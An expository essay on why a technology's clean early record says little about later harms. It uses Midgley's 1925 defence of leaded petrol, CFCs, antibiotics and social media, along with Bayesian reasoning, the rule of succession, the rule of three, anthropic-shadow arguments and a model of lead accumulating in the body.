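# When early benefits of a technology are weak evidence about later harms

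## A good early record and what it was taken to prove

The most readily available evidence about whether a technology will do harm is its record so far. A product that has sold well for years without apparent harm looks safe, and often is, but some products with records like that went on to do serious damage. Lead in petrol harmed children's brains. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. How much a good early record should reassure a forecaster depends largely on how the harm would come about, such as through slow accumulation in the body or a change in how people use the product.

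In May 1925 Thomas Midgley argued plainly for trusting leaded petrol's early record. His laboratory at General Motors had found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead, a liquid, stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early and reduces their power. The company began selling the treated petrol in February 1923 under the name Ethyl. In October 1924 five men died at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, that was processing the additive. As the historians Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), New York City and many other places then banned the fuel, and the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference for 20 May 1925.

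Midgley gave his defence in advance to The World, a New York newspaper, which printed it on 9 May as *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925). He told the reporter that the "one paramount fact" was that perhaps 300 million gallons had been sold over two years, through 20,000 stations in 28 states, without affecting a single station or garage man. He thought this "large-scale service test" was better proof than anything a laboratory could offer.

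Later in the same interview, Midgley said exhaust posed no danger to the public, then added that the company had not tested what engines discharged in the streets. He said only the Bureau of Mines in Pittsburgh had the equipment to do that. When asked whether anyone had run tests on human beings, he said no: "Our tests consist of observing our men and seeing that nothing happens." The Bureau had exposed animals to exhaust in work funded by General Motors and had reported no danger, but critics at Harvard found the work inadequate.

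Midgley's record included the men who sold and pumped the diluted fuel, but not the men who made the additive. Rosner and Markowitz report that of the 49 who worked with it at Bayway, more than 80 per cent died or suffered severe poisoning. Midgley attributed the deaths to ignorance of the compound's effects, which he said had since been remedied. He washed his hands in pure tetraethyl lead in front of the reporter to show how safe it was, although a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

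### Three claims in one argument

Midgley's defence treats three claims as one, though each needs different evidence: that the product is useful, that nobody has seen it do harm, and that it will do no harm. The sale of three hundred million gallons is good evidence of usefulness, since motorists do not keep buying a fuel that does nothing for them. The check-up of garage men is some evidence that nobody had seen harm, at least of the kind a check-up finds in healthy adult workers. Neither is direct evidence about people nobody had examined, or about what a much larger quantity of lead might do over thirty years.

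To infer future safety from a clean record, Midgley also had to assume that any harm would appear within two years, that somebody would recognise it, and that the country would go on using the fuel in roughly the same way. The Surgeon General's committee expressed a reservation about the last of these assumptions when it found no good grounds for a ban in 1926. Nobody at the May conference defended the assumptions at any length. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health, also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, simply told the meeting that 27 months of public use "should have sufficed to bring out some mishaps and poisonings". Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), identify two weak assumptions in that statement: that statistics gathered for other purposes would reveal a new hazard, and that two years was long enough for one to appear. They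 describe the general mistake as taking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

Still, the inference is reasonable for some harms. If the diluted fuel had been prone to explode at the pump or poison attendants within a week, there would have been casualties across the 20,000 stations, so their absence was good evidence against such dangers. At Bayway, the effects of concentrated tetraethyl lead had become obvious within days. Anyone whose idea of poisoning came from Bayway could reasonably expect any poisoning at the garages to appear as quickly.

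Midgley also treated the sales figure as evidence of safety as well as demand, so the more fuel was sold, the better tested it seemed. Public officials had reasoned in the same way before the fuel went on sale. In 1922 an assistant surgeon general proposed that the Public Health Service investigate it. The director of the division concerned objected that the work might take a year, and that trial under ordinary conditions should show whether there was a risk to people. This meant relying on customers' use of the fuel as the test, but nobody had arranged to collect the results.

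*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes the benefits of innovation as typically expected, concrete, immediate and enjoyed by identifiable buyers and sellers, while the harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and shared. An early record will therefore usually show more of the benefits than of the harms, even if the harms eventually outweigh the benefits. The 1925 conference had direct evidence of what lead did for engines but almost none of its effects on the public.

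A technology's usefulness can be a reason to run a risk, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation told the conference that the additive was an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. A forecaster could accept everything Howard said about saving petroleum and still have learned nothing about the dangers of lead.

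### Six terms

Each of Midgley's missing premises has a name, and a few definitions make the later cases easier to compare.

The *early record* of a technology is what people have observed of its benefits and harms by the time of the forecast. For a new roof, it might be two winters without a leak. *Late harm* is serious harm that appears, or that people recognise, only after the technology is in wide use. An example would be a brand of plastic water pipe that begins to split in its tenth year, after builders have put it behind the walls of a million houses. Harm that people recognise late may have been happening from the start.

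*Latency* is the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of its harm. For sunburn it is a few hours. *Detection probability* is the chance that somebody notices a harm that has already occurred and traces it to its cause. A diner who wakes up ill may blame a virus, leaving the restaurant's reputation intact. Detection was a concern in 1925. Frederick Flinn, who ran animal tests of the diluted fuel at Columbia University, concluded that a man with the same exposure would inevitably absorb lead. But he doubted that the symptoms would be marked enough for the average scientist to recognise, as The World reported two weeks after Midgley's interview.

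A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined group of comparable cases. If 12 of the last 100 trains on a line ran late, the base rate of lateness is 12 per cent, and a traveller who knows nothing else about tomorrow's train should start with that as the chance it will be late. A *regime change* is a change in conditions after which the relationships seen in past data no longer hold. A commuter who times the drive to work in August will underestimate how long it takes in September, when the schools reopen.

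Latency, low detection probability and regime change can all produce a record that shows no harm, but they call for different remedies. Waiting longer helps if the harm is delayed. If harm is already present and people are failing to notice it, waiting may achieve little, and better measurement is needed. Regime change is harder to address because there may be no harm to find under present conditions, however long or carefully anyone looks.

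### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for a record longer than two years before deciding anything can make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that people could control a technology early in its life, but cannot know enough then about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

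A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects depend on how people build it into their work and habits, so there is little to observe until it has spread. By then it is harder to withdraw, because firms have invested in it, customers have come to depend on it, and more people have an interest in keeping it. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation could suspend sales of leaded petrol by announcing it at the end of a one-day meeting. By 1937, according to Needleman and Gee, at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained the additive. When the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a reduction in 1973, the producers fought it in the courts, and the American phase-out was not complete until 1995. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, estimated that it took sixty years to remove lead from petrol, compared with two to introduce it.

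Despite the dilemma, it is sometimes possible to control a technology in time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does its damage through an old mechanism, which people can study without waiting for a record: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Leaded petrol was new, for example, but physicians had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before the first sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust from exhaust would probably hang low over busy streets. After the Bayway deaths in 1924, the Workers' Health Bureau, a group of labour activists, called for a united stand against lead in petrol and, as Rosner and Markowitz report, argued that the general public was in danger as well as the workers. At the 1925 conference, Yandell Henderson,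 a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be nearly universal before the public and the government recognised the danger. Clark and Henderson had no count of deaths to set against the number of gallons Midgley cited.

CFCs fit Collingridge's description better. In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency classes their effect on the ozone layer as "ignorance" before 1974, because nobody knew of the effect and so couldn't estimate its probability. It classes resistance arising from antibiotics in animal feed as "uncertainty" from 1969 on, because people knew the kind of harm but not how likely it was. A forecaster who doesn't know of a harm has little to go on except the technology's record, while one who knows the kind of harm also has an argument for expecting it, and has to decide how much weight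 to give that argument when the record still looks good.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts. Genus and Stirling list the remedies he proposed, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment so that mistakes stay easy to correct.

### Four cases

Leaded petrol, CFCs, antibiotics and social media each had a good early record that defenders could cite. Each led to harm, or allegedly did, in a different way.

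| Technology | Wide use | Main benefit | First specific warning | Harm accepted | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1930s | Smoother, more powerful engines; fuel saved | 1922 in private, 1924 in public | 1970s | Off sale for road vehicles worldwide since 2021; lead remains in soils |
| CFCs | 1930s in refrigerators, 1950s in spray cans | Coolants and propellants that neither burn nor poison | 1974 | 1985–1987 | Almost wholly phased out; ozone layer recovering |
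| Antibiotics | 1940s | Cures for bacterial infections | 1945 | 1969 for use in animal feed; earlier in hospitals | Still essential; resistance a major threat |
| Social media | 2000s and 2010s | Contact, entertainment, information | 2010s, for adolescents' mental health | Not settled | **Disputed** |

The acceptance dates in the table are the least precise, because acceptance is seldom a single event. The chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* shows that the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica. American regulators acted on a chemical argument when no damage was yet visible. The table uses 1987, when measurements had supported the argument and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. For lead, it gives the decade in which American regulators recognised that children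 could suffer brain damage without any obvious symptoms.

Accepting that a technology causes harm does not end the harm. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization expects ozone over the Antarctic to return to its 1980 level only around 2066. Antibiotics differ from the other technologies whose harms are accepted, because nobody proposes to give them up. *A review of the predictors of antimicrobial use and resistance* calls resistance a major threat to global health. Resistance threatens people mainly by taking away a benefit they have come to rely on.

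Social media belongs in the table as an open question, unlike leaded petrol, whose harms are well established. Researchers disagree about whether social media has harmed adolescents' mental health and, if so, how much.

All four are in the table because serious harm followed, or because critics say it did. Such a list can show how a good early record misled people, but not how often harm appears late. Estimating that rate would also require counting the technologies whose records were clean for the first two or twenty years and stayed clean.

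## How much a clean record should lower a forecast of harm

Suppose a forecaster gives a new technology a 20 per cent chance of doing serious late harm. Five years pass, sales grow, and nobody detects any such harm. The forecaster should lower the estimate, because a hazardous technology might well have caused visible harm by then. The size of the reduction depends on how likely a hazardous technology was to cause visible harm in that time.

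### The calculation

Bayes' rule is the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival hypothesis is true.

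Here the evidence is a clean record, meaning that nobody has detected serious harm so far. Let *q* be the chance that a hazardous technology would have shown detectable harm by now. If the technology is hazardous, a clean record has probability 1 − q. If it is safe, a clean record has probability of about 1. (Safe technologies sometimes attract mistaken reports of harm, but so do hazardous ones, and the two roughly cancel.) The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − q:

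*odds of harm after a clean record = odds before × (1 − q)*

If q is 0.05, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.2375. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 19.2 per cent, so five years without trouble have lowered the forecast by less than one percentage point. If q is 0.9, the odds fall to 0.025 and the forecast to 2.4 per cent.

| Chance that harm would have shown by now (q) | Likelihood ratio (1 − q) | Forecast of harm, starting from 20% |
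|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 19.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.25% |

The length of the record affects the result only through q. Five years is ample time for some harms to appear but far too short for others.

### Where q comes from

For harm to show up in a record, people must have had enough exposure to cause it, the latency must have passed, and somebody must have detected the harm. If each of these probabilities assumes that the conditions before it hold, q is their product:

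*q = chance that exposure was sufficient × chance that the latency has passed × chance of detection*

Suppose there is an even chance that people have used a product heavily enough to be hurt by it, a one in five chance that the injury would have appeared already, and an even chance that a doctor would have connected it to the product. Then q, the chance that the record would already show the harm if it were real, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.05. A clean record would therefore be almost no evidence that the product is safe, even though none of the three chances is very low by itself.

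q cannot exceed its smallest factor, because the factors multiply. Midgley's sales raised exposure but could not shorten the latency of a slow poison. Wider use can help with detection, since a doctor who sees thirty unusual cases is more likely to suspect a common cause than one who sees only one. It helps much less if the harm looks like an ordinary illness, because doctors then all tend to miss it for the same reason.

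A clean record is strong evidence against a harm that would come quickly, look distinctive and occur under the conditions in which people already use the product. If an electric kettle had a fault that gave its users shocks, it would do so within weeks of going on sale, and users would know the kettle was the cause. After a year of wide sales, q for that fault might be 0.99, so a clean record would cut a 20 per cent forecast to a quarter of one per cent. The same record would be weak evidence about whether the kettle's lining sheds something that damages the kidneys over decades. A forecaster therefore needs a separate q for each kind of harm.

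### Why usefulness is weaker evidence still

The absence of visible harm helps somewhat to distinguish safe technologies from hazardous ones, but usefulness barely does. Buyers choose useful products, so nearly every technology that reaches wide use is useful, including those that people later regret. If nine in ten widely sold products are useful, both among those that later prove harmful and among those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and learning that a product is useful should not change the forecast of harm.

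In some fields the ratio may even be slightly above 1. A drug that acts strongly on the body can both cure and injure more than one that does very little. Usefulness also increases sales, so if the technology turns out to be harmful, more people will have used it by the time anyone finds out. Usefulness improves the evidence about safety only by increasing exposure, and only for harms that appear quickly and are easy to recognize.

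Benefits still matter when deciding whether to adopt a technology. Suppose a product has a 19.2 per cent chance of being hazardous, and would do 40 units of harm if it were. The expected harm is about 7.7 units. On these figures, the product is worth having if its benefits are worth 10 units, but not if they are worth 5. The chance of harm is 19.2 per cent in both cases, and lowering it because the benefits are large would count them twice.

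### Two rules for records with no failures

Forecasters often don't know enough about the hazard to estimate q. Statisticians have two old rules that turn a run of clean trials into a number without that knowledge.

Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has occurred m times in a row has a probability of (m + 1)/(m + 2) of occurring again (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). This holds if the trials are independent with the same unknown chance of success, and if every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first trial. If the event is "a year without harm", the chance of harm in the next year is 1/4 after two clean years and 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, after twenty.

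The rule is for someone who has a count and knows nothing else. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. Later writers mocked him for this, but Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

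Even if its assumptions hold, the rule is much more reassuring about next year than about the long run. The English philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that, after n clean trials, the chance that a whole series of N trials will be clean is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After two clean years, the chance of one more is therefore 3/4, or 75 per cent, while the chance of thirty more is 3/33, or 9 per cent.

The answer also depends on what the forecaster counts as a trial. Counting months instead of years lowers the 9 per cent to 6.5 per cent. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two imaginary seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a two in three chance of another quiet decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil propose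 a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After a clean period of length T, the chance of a further clean period of length t is 1/(1 + t/T). For two clean years followed by thirty more, the chance is 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

Taken literally, the formula would give a garden hose with a two-year clean record a 94 per cent chance of doing serious harm within the next thirty years. Sevilla and Erdil warn of this problem. Their rule works as if one harmful event had already happened, so it performs badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait before any harm. The rule is a default for forecasters who have no other information about a technology, and most forecasters have some about garden hoses.

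The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the chance of harm, not a forecast of it. If the chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any risk larger than 3/n would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. According to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, if no patient in a study of 100 has a given reaction, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and if none in 1,000 has it, the rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

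*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an older case of a dye that radiologists inject to make organs visible. The established dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 patients and see no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the new dye's reaction rate, so the clean record is compatible with a dye twelve times as dangerous as the old one. If the new dye were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78 per cent chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so q for that hypothesis is only 0.22.

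A best guess can be far below the rule's upper limit. Winkler and colleagues start by assuming that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95 per cent chance that its rate is below 0.75 per cent. After the 167 clean cases, they estimate the next patient's risk at 0.022 per cent, compared with the rule's limit of 1.8 per cent.

They also show that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder, while their own estimate of that rate gave 5.3 per cent. The upper limit overstated the false-positive rate and so made the disorder look less likely than it was.

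Both rules count only the harm that somebody noticed. If doctors recognise one serious reaction in ten, the upper limit after 167 apparently clean cases rises from 1.8 per cent to 18 per cent.

### Exchangeability, and three ways to lose it

Both rules also assume *exchangeability*, meaning that future cases come from the same conditions as past ones, so their order does not matter. For example, a run with one accident is equally probable whether the accident comes first, last or in the middle. Drawing balls from an urn and putting them back meets this condition. Zabell describes how nineteenth-century logicians argued over whether nature resembles such an urn, and George Boole observed that the rule of succession is valid only where it does.

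For late harm it often fails, since a person's second year of exposure to a slow poison is not interchangeable with the thirtieth.

In the best-known illustration, from Bertrand Russell's *On Induction* (1912), a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. A chicken that used the rule of succession would, after a hundred meals, put the chance of another at 101/102, and it would be most confident on the morning it died. This confidence is a mistake because a farmer fattening a chicken for the table feeds it as reliably as one keeping it as a pet, so the meals are not evidence of which kind of farmer it has. In terms of Bayes' rule, q is roughly zero until the last day, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.

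Russell still thought that we can reason from experience, but he held that a probability is always relative to the data one has. Somebody who has seen many white swans may reasonably expect the next to be white, but should be less sure if they also know that colour varies a great deal within animal species. Similarly, however many meals it had eaten, the chicken would have needed some knowledge of farming to make a better forecast.

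The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after 24 shuttle flights without such a loss. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He reported this in his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. The 24 safe flights could hardly have settled which estimate was right. The probability of 24 safe flights is 79 per cent at the engineers' figure and almost 100 per cent at the managers'. A forecaster who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have lowered the probability that the engineers were right only from 50 to 44 per cent.

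Feynman compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". With one cartridge in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the risk is one in six on every pull. Surviving earlier pulls doesn't change that, because the player already knows the odds. Without a fresh spin, the risk on the second pull rises to one in five. Somebody who doesn't know whether the gun is loaded learns only a little from a click. If there was an even chance that it held one cartridge, one click lowers that chance to about 45 per cent.

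The shuttle's record was clean in that nobody had died, but on several flights hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The rings were not designed to erode. Officials noted that a ring had to be cut three times as deep as the erosion before it failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load has no safety factor. He argued that a system with a fairly high risk of disaster will usually show troubles and near failures first. These are more frequent than disasters, so a forecaster who looks for them can work with a higher q. Such troubles had appeared on the shuttle, but NASA managers still counted those flights as successes.

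Financial economists meet the same difficulty in what they call the *peso problem*. Mexico held its currency at 12.50 pesos to the dollar from 1954 until August 1976. For years before that rate was abandoned, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, and anyone who looked only at the exchange rate would have thought the extra interest was almost free profit. Then the government let the peso float, and it soon lost more than a third of its dollar value. The extra interest had compensated investors for the risk of a devaluation, which the earlier exchange-rate data did not show.

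A long record can miss such a risk. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a 40 per cent devaluation, which would justify about two percentage points of extra interest a year. There would still be a 36 per cent chance of no devaluation in twenty years, and anyone who estimated the risk from those years alone would put it at zero.

The chicken's feedings contained no hint of its fate, but the peso's record included a warning alongside the reassuring exchange rate. That warning was the interest rate, which was visible all along and reflected the judgement of people who had money at stake.

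### Whether this reasoning could excuse any fear

One worry is that these arguments would protect any fear from refutation. Someone convinced that a new food colouring causes dementia could indefinitely blame long latency or inattentive doctors for the lack of reported cases.

In the formula, a low q cannot raise a forecast. It only stops the clean record from lowering it, so a harm that warranted a probability of one in a thousand at the start still warrants no more than that. Showing that a record is uninformative is not a reason to expect the harm.

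Each factor in q is also a claim about the world, which its proponent has to defend with reasons others can check. A proponent of a long latency has to offer a mechanism, such as slow accumulation, or a precedent in a similar substance. If they claim that the chance of detection is low, they have to explain what doctors would see and why they would miss it.

Once someone has committed to such an account, q usually rises with time. Suppose the claim is that the colouring's effects would appear between 5 and 25 years after it came into wide use, with each year equally likely, and that doctors would then have a 90 per cent chance of identifying them. After two years q is zero, and a 20 per cent forecast should not change. After fifteen years q is 0.45 and the forecast is 12 per cent. After twenty-five years q is 0.9 and the forecast is 2.4 per cent. If the proponent then says that the latency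 is forty years, that is a different hypothesis, and it should get only the share of the original 20 per cent that it would have had at the start. A forecaster can prevent this switch by dividing the starting probability among short, medium and long latencies in advance, then ruling them out in turn as the clean record lengthens.

The objection is stronger when the feared harm depends on a change in conditions, because q may then stay near zero for as long as present conditions last. The forecast's proponent needs evidence that conditions will change and that harm would follow. Without it, the only support for the forecast is its starting probability, which can be disputed.

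### Catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them

All these calculations assume that somebody survives to keep the record. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) consider catastrophes severe enough to kill everyone, such as a very large asteroid impact. If one had happened in the recent past, nobody would be here to find traces of it. They argue that the historical record therefore makes these events seem rarer than they are, and call the part of history that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow".

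Their simplest model has two quantities: the chance P that a catastrophe happens in some period, and the chance S that humanity survives if it does. Among the histories in which people are still alive at the end, the proportion that contain a catastrophe is

*PS / (1 − P + PS)*

If P is 0.5 and S is 0.1, the result is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would typically find in their past. As S approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should have any confidence in a historical estimate of the chance of an event that would certainly end humanity. In the terms used above, they treat q as zero for any survivor.

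In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees responded to the fear that particle colliders might trigger a collapse of the vacuum, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy all ordinary matter. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years, and that the Earth and Moon were still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that observers would find the Earth and Moon intact however frequent such collapses were, because there would be no observers wherever a collapse had happened.

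Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this reasoning. He argues that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence. Life's long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and the factor of 5.5 comes from leaving that evidence out.

Suppose a planet's history has 22 periods and contains two huge volcanic eruptions, a rate of 1 in 11, and that each eruption had a 90 per cent chance of ending life. If the true chance of an eruption were 1 in 2 per period, life would survive all 22 periods about twice in a million tries, compared with 15 per cent of the time if the chance were 1 in 11. Survival alone therefore favours the lower chance by roughly 79,000 to 1.

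If the higher chance is correct, we should expect two eruptions on a planet where life survived, so a record of two favours the higher chance by about 15 to 1. Ćirković and colleagues are right that this effect exists. But the two pieces of evidence together still favour 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1. The observed rate is therefore a good guide here, as Thomas says it is whenever the record is long enough.

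The main question is whether people may count their own survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas imagines an observer on Mars who has watched the Earth all along and whose existence never depended on what happened there. She can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth can know all the same facts, and differs only in knowing "I am the one on Earth", which Thomas thinks is irrelevant to how often volcanoes erupt. He accepts that this step is controversial, because philosophers disagree about how learning who and where you are should affect your other beliefs. On some views, the two observers should not reason from the known chances in the ordinary way.

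It is sometimes possible to estimate a risk without settling whether survival counts as evidence. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) sought a limit on the frequency of cosmic disasters that didn't rely on survival as evidence. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, so they inferred, at 95 per cent confidence, that the typical interval between disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that the straightforward method, which counts survival as evidence, gives 4.5 billion years. The choice of method therefore changes the answer for this hazard by less than a factor of two.

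Neither method helps much with a new technology. Humanity's long survival is evidence about hazards that were present throughout, which excludes a machine first built last year. Colliders are an exception because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions, including in distant stars whose destruction astronomers would have survived to see.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that a clean record sets an upper limit on a risk but does not estimate it. Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York started its heavy-ion collider, one group of physicists used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the chance the collider would destroy the Earth was below 1 in 50 million, and called this safe. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population and found that it still allowed for 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious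 limit, based on the survival of the Moon, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths.

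## Harm that builds up slowly in the body: leaded fuel

The two-year record that Midgley cited in 1925 was even less informative than it looked, because lead accumulates. A person who breathes in and swallows a little lead every day doesn't fall ill from any one day's dose. The body excretes some of the lead it absorbs and stores most of the rest in bone, where it can stay for decades. Chronic poisoning depends on how much lead has built up in the body, as well as on how much the person takes in each day.

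Suppose a body absorbs an amount I each year, and that lead stays in it for τ years on average. The body then loses a fraction 1/τ of its stock each year, so the stock B grows at the rate I − B/τ. Starting from nothing, after t years it reaches

*B(t) = I·τ·(1 − e^(−t/τ))*

The stock of lead levels off at I·τ, when the body loses as much as it takes in. Suppose τ is 20 years, a plausible figure for bone, and someone absorbs 10 milligrams a year, so the final level is 200 milligrams. The stock is 19 milligrams after two years, or 9.5 per cent of the final level, and 126 milligrams after twenty. If illness began at half the final level, it would take almost 14 years to appear. Even a survey of everyone in the country with two years' exposure would find nobody ill, so q, the chance that a real harm would have shown by then, would be zero.

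This example assumes a constant yearly intake, but sales of leaded petrol grew for half a century. If intake doubled every ten years, the stock after two years would be only 1.5 per cent of the stock after forty. At about three grams of lead a gallon, the 300 million gallons sold by May 1925 contained roughly 1,000 tons of lead. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, puts American use at more than 100,000 tons a year by the early 1950s and 270,000 by the early 1970s. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, puts the peak at about 200,000 tons a year. At either peak rate, Americans burned as much lead every two days as in the whole period covered by Midgley's record.

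The equation with τ at 20 years describes lead in an adult's skeleton better than lead in a small child's brain. Lead leaves the blood much faster than it leaves bone, so a toddler's blood level mostly reflects recent intake, and the brain is developing while that lead circulates. The early record was misleading about children mainly because there was still so little lead in the streets and because nobody examined the children.

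Even at the peak, a doctor would have seen little sign of harm. Needleman and Gee describe the effects of low exposure as weaker cognition, a shorter attention span and disruptive behaviour, without the convulsions or coma of acute poisoning. A child who scores 98 on an IQ test instead of 103 seems healthy, and no one can know that five points are missing. The loss is easier to find in a population. On a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70. If everyone loses five points, that share rises to 4.8 per cent, while the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent. Researchers can detect this shift only by comparing large groups of children with different lead levels, which nobody did on any scale until the 1970s.

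### What the conference heard

Several speakers at the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May 1925 understood well that lead builds up in the body. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) drew on a transcript of the discussion for their official report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*.

The deaths at the plants were the reason for the meeting in Washington. Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist, estimated that 11 to 15 men had died and another 50 to 100 had been poisoned. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau added up the figures that speakers had given during the day and got 149 poisonings. Kovarik's later figures for the three sites come to at least 19 deaths. But all these men had made or blended the concentrated additive. Their deaths proved that tetraethyl lead was dangerous but did not show what a trace of it in petrol would do, and the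 companies could treat them as a problem to be solved inside the factories.

Animal experiments came closer to the public's exposure. Frederick Flinn of Columbia put petrol containing one part in a thousand of tetraethyl lead on some animals' skin and made other animals inhale its fumes. Both groups stored lead in their bodies. The Bureau of Mines found no effect from exhaust, although Henderson pointed out that lead made up a tenth of the dust in its test chamber. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's introduction to the 1926 report, both teams agreed that only human experience under working conditions could show how real the hazard was.

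Henderson objected that lead builds up in the body and that tens of thousands of Americans might already be carrying some. A little more, he said, might sicken a painter or typesetter who could barely excrete lead as fast as he took it in. From the proportion of lead to carbon monoxide in exhaust, Henderson estimated that someone in heavy traffic would inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours, which was half the daily amount that would almost certainly cause poisoning.

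Henderson's arithmetic implies about 110 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. According to Needleman and Gee, Philadelphia's air contained between 1.3 and 1.6 micrograms in 1977. Air on busy streets contains more lead than a city's average, but his estimate was probably still much too high. He was right that lead would accumulate and that few doctors would notice.

At the meeting, Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist in Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired to study the hazard, reported that his control animals had absorbed lead even though he had not dosed them. He blamed returned cans of concentrated fluid stored near the laboratory. He had also looked for men who could not have been exposed to the new fuel, and had found them through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold it. The first ten he tested all had lead in their excreta, which he said surprised him as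 much as anyone there.

Joseph Aub of Harvard could not reproduce the finding. His group had analysed bone from 26 people who had lost limbs and found no lead in the bone of 19 of them. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, concluded that Kehoe had made some technical error and that the conference should disregard his human results. Henderson's colleague Haggard thought leaded petrol had already contaminated everyone, though this was hard to reconcile with the choice of Columbus. Kehoe later settled instead on the explanation that lead in the body was natural.

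Lead in the controls, whatever its source, made them a poor comparison group. If exposed men carry 12 units of lead and controls carry 10, a study measures only the effect of the extra two units and can easily miss the harm from all 12.

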